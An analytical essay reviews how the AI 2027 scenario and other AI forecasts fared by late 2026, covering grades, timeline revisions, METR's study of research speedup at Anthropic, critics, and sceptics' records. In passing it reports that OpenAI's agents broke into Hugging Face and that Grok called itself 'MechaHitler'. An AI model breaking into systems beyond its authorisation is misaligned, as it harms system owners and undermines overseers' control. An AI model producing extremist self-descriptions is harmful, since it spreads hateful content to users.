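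The grade for research speedup is even harder to interpret. Nobody had measured the speedup directly, so the team compared its guess for early 2026 with its guess from April 2025. Between the two guesses, METR published its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The AI Futures Project said its original estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it didn't know about that study. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a team member said the 17% score was mostly due to the team changing its mind about the level of the speedup, and much less to slower growth. The team member also explained that the 80% a commenter had cited for revenue is the average of the grades for revenue and valuation, and that revenue alone was ahead of the scenario.

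The grades were not flattering to the team, and it published a spreadsheet of every prediction, so self-interest is probably a smaller problem than the choice of measures. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check from autumn 2025, was more favorable. It found that nearly everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September, and described progress as weeks behind the scenario. But a delay of one month after about five months means events were moving at roughly 80% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the events predicted for January 2027 would happen in June 2027.

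#### Claims without numbers

The team thought that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace. *AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July, demonstrated it booking a trip, and struggled to find users for it. Coding agents did better, as predicted. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year by September.

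Other claims were too easy or too vague to be much of a test. A long passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already accurate when the team wrote it. *AI 2027* also said that companies would update their models "frequently". The team counted this as correct, but a reader who took it to mean retraining every day or week gave it a B at best. The team also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as Bing's Sydney unless users provoked them. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had written and partly on its own, and the team couldn't decide whether that counted.

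Cotra had a similar problem with her own forecasts for 2026. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that the prediction had failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous. Judging the prediction requires deciding who wrote the paper and whether an unreviewed proof is good enough.

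Counting correct claims also gives minor details the same weight as central assumptions. The team's clearest miss was the leading company's advantage over its American competitors. *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain a lead of 3 to 9 months, and the team judged the real lead to be 0 to 2 months. The committee's vote is decisive only because of that lead, so this miss matters more to the plot than whether agents took their instructions through Slack, which the team also thought it had overstated.

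Nobody could grade the claims about alignment. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong pointed out that nobody can check whether a model was aligned until something goes wrong. The scenario correctly predicted that companies would be unsure whether their models were aligned, but sceptics and believers would both have predicted that.

### How the authors' forecasts moved

The team has revised its dates several times, and readers can easily compare dates that refer to different things.

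| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Medians of 2029 (Kokotajlo) and the early 2030s (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

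In December 2025, the AI Futures Project made its first big revision, replacing its old model with one that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's story, compared the scenario's date of 2027 with new dates of the early 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

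According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the team complained in January that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared its old most likely year with its new medians, which made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication and 2029 in February 2026, although the two dates may not refer to exactly the same milestone. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) also changed the milestone, reporting that the team now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, whereas the dates in the February grading were for automated coding.

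The dates then moved earlier in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, which was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved them slightly earlier again. It also introduced what became the team's favourite method, which extrapolates the part of coding uplift above 1. For example, an uplift of 1.5 has an excess of 0.5, and if that excess doubles three times, it reaches 4 and the uplift reaches 5. The team extends this growth until the uplift matches the level expected from fully automated coding.

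The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland's median date for SAR went from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. Lifland and colleagues estimated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
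| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most of them extend a short data series from Anthropic, so if Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be temporary, their dates will all be too early. The last method is also sensitive to small additions. Its predicted date moved later when the team required each run to match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November.

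### Behind on tests and ahead on speed

By November 2026 the team said that progress on its graded measures was slower than in *AI 2027*, but that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both claims can be true, because the grades mostly compare how much AI has progressed since April 2025, whereas METR estimated how fast Anthropic is progressing now.

In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of progress, the overall speedup of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues infer requires software research to be about 2.4 times as fast (half of 2.4 plus half of 1 is 1.7). Revenue is also ahead of the scenario. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic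 was actually earning around $65 billion.

*AI 2027* looks much worse on time horizons. The typical model run that matched the scenario reached an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd had forecast about six hours, one-twentieth as long, and thought in October that this was on track. The same measure had a grade of 1.04 in February. But a faster-than-exponential curve rises slowly at first, so matching its early part is weak evidence about the later, steep part.

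AI may be able to speed up research considerably before it can finish three-week projects alone. If so, the scenario links test scores to research speed incorrectly, and its later stages could arrive sooner than the grade of 75% implies. Alternatively, the estimate of 1.7 may be too high, in which case the 75% grade is still the better guide.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam prefers the second explanation. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs on their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high by this standard, and that the gap grew between June and October.

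The comparison is a little unfair to the team, which made its forecast in METR's units and warned that real tasks would be harder. METR also timed people who were new to the code, but that would explain a tenfold gap more easily than a hundredfold one. The scenario also requires AI to do a company's real work, so slow growth on real tasks counts against it even if the forecast was right in METR's units.

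### Good updating or a loose model

In August even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the team inferred in November. An event that unlikely should make forecasters doubt the model as well as the date. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident in her model, and a rival model gave the event a 40% chance. Once the event has happened, her confidence in her own model should fall from 90% to 47%:

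(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.47

The team's last method kept the model but discarded the runs that didn't match events. Fewer than 400 of the 10,000 runs would remain, and all of them would share the model's assumptions about what happens next. If the model missed the acceleration because one of those assumptions is wrong, the remaining runs are wrong in the same way. The team knew this, which is partly why it also used simpler methods. It listed possible reasons for the model's failure, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

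The forecasters deserve more credit than their model does. In February they listed the measures they would watch in 2026, with studies of AI's effect on research first. When a large piece of evidence of that kind arrived, they changed their minds within a week. They have also revised their dates in both directions, as good forecasters should expect to. If they could tell in advance that their next revision would make the dates earlier, they should already have made them earlier.

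In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi says the November updates look like corrections people should have made months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid progress. He notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup about six weeks before METR's report. Zvi agrees with the direction of the updates but not their size. He puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that others now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility.

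One reader of the February grading asked whether people would see big swings in the forecast coming. Another supported the concern by quoting Scott Alexander's retrospective on an older forecast by Cotra, which estimated when companies could afford enough compute to match the human brain. She was close on spending and on the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the rate she assumed makes algorithms about 3.7 times as efficient, while the true rate makes them about 243 times as efficient. A model with many parts can still depend on one guessed number. In the team's model, a likely candidate is how much AI speeds up research at a given level of ability.

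#### Other responses to the November update

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but then became less comfortable with them. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would be foolish not to give more chips to researchers whom AI had made more productive. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, he calculates that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

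Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic staff's reports of enormous gains. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about this kind of trade, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts those answers into a speedup of about 1.3. This is a useful check on the Anthropic reports, but it leaves out any help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2, so the total effect of AI must be larger.

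OpenAI's measurements also point to a smaller effect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving. OpenAI also released richer data than Anthropic did. Tadepalli complains that people have updated lopsidedly, and a three-year change in response to a heavily redacted report on one company looks large compared with OpenAI's finding. Google DeepMind's recent catching-up is further evidence for him. If better internal models gave a company a decisive advantage in research, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind.

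His most important objection is that METR studied whether AI can automate AI research, but its report has no evidence on whether an automated researcher would soon become good at everything else. Many sceptics could accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt this next step, because it may require data from the outside world. The report therefore gives them little reason to accept a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

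In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also separates the two questions, updating strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon but only moderately towards that automation leading to an intelligence explosion.

Events will soon test the new forecast, because 2027 has nearly begun. But the forecast applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The team wants companies to slow down, and OpenAI paused some of its training several times in 2026. If SAR hasn't arrived by the end of 2027 and companies have paused for a few months, the forecasters and their critics will disagree about whether the forecast failed. They could avoid some of this disagreement by agreeing now on how long a pause must last to count as a substantial slowdown.

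### Two older schedules

#### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post allows a longer test than *AI 2027* because all the post's dates have passed. Nardo (2026) checked the post claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found a clear pattern.

| Held up | Did not |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves, then act as agents | AI propaganda surges |
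| By 2023, revenue is high enough to pay for training runs of over $100 million | The internet splits into ideological blocs, such as a Christian one |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles |
| 2026 is the age of the AI assistant | AI changes people's political views |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies shape what they say | |

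Most of the claims about technology came true, unlike most of those about politics and culture. Kokotajlo agrees that his prediction about propaganda failed and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*, in which China merges its AI companies' efforts by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo thinks that forecasters predicted technology well by extending straight lines on graphs, but that they can't use graphs to predict how voters will react to a disaster or whether America and China will negotiate. If she is right, the forecasters' record gives the least reason to trust the parts of a scenario that matter most from now on. The theft, the committee vote and the president's decisions in *AI 2027* are claims of the kind that Kokotajlo got wrong in 2021.

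The post also ended in 2026, before the difficult stages. Kokotajlo had meant to continue until AGI and beyond, but he "chickened out", as he wrote when announcing *AI 2027*. His success is therefore evidence that he can forecast assistants and agents, but it doesn't test his views on automated research or superintelligence.

#### Moravec's robots

The roboticist Hans Moravec published a much longer schedule in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, about one per decade, and compared their minds to those of animals.

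| Date | Comparable mind | What the robots could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | Follow programs for many kinds of chores |
| 2020 | Mouse | Learn from their own successes and failures |
| 2030 | Monkey | Imagine the results of an action before trying it |
| 2040 | Human | Reason about abstract problems |

Two of these dates have passed without the robots he described. In 2010 people could buy a robot that vacuumed floors, but not one that also cooked and tidied. By 2020 researchers had taught robots to learn by trial and error, but no general-purpose robot was on sale to ordinary households. The humanoid robots of 2025 were still mostly for research and marketing.

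A pace is useful only while events follow the scenario's order, so a grader should check the order first. Moravec's first generation was due 11 years after publication and had still not arrived after 27, so the pace is at most 41%. At that rate, his fourth generation would not appear before about 2100. Yet language models can already reason about many abstract problems, which Moravec left until last, while robots still struggle in a cluttered kitchen. His order followed the evolution of animals, but machines have developed in a different order.

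### How the sceptics did

Sceptics and cautious experts have a poor recent record on what AI can do, most clearly in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to validate the result. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted this kind of progress, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

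Optimists got dates wrong too, but often by less. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was wrong, but if the September result holds up, his date was about nine months too early, while the median researcher's was 28 years too late. It rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false. Todd found that only the heads of AI companies had tended to be too optimistic, and that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

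Professional forecasters also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Todd's forecasts were mostly too slow, though his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

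The errors ran in both directions. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model got 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

Some sceptical predictions are still open. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) called *AI 2027* "way off" and predicted that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. The first prediction already looks doubtful, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The second is hard to grade because "meaningfully" is as vague as "frequently" in *AI 2027*. Most of Anthropic's speedup comes from AI that helps human researchers, so a sceptic could say that people are still doing the improving.

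Sceptics have done better on the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and there hasn't been one. But Todd, who thinks AI could transform the economy within years, predicted the same in 2025, so the result doesn't yet show which camp is right. *AI 2027* also describes little economic upheaval before late 2026. The two camps' predictions diverge in 2027, when the scenario has AI doing a quarter of remote jobs by October.
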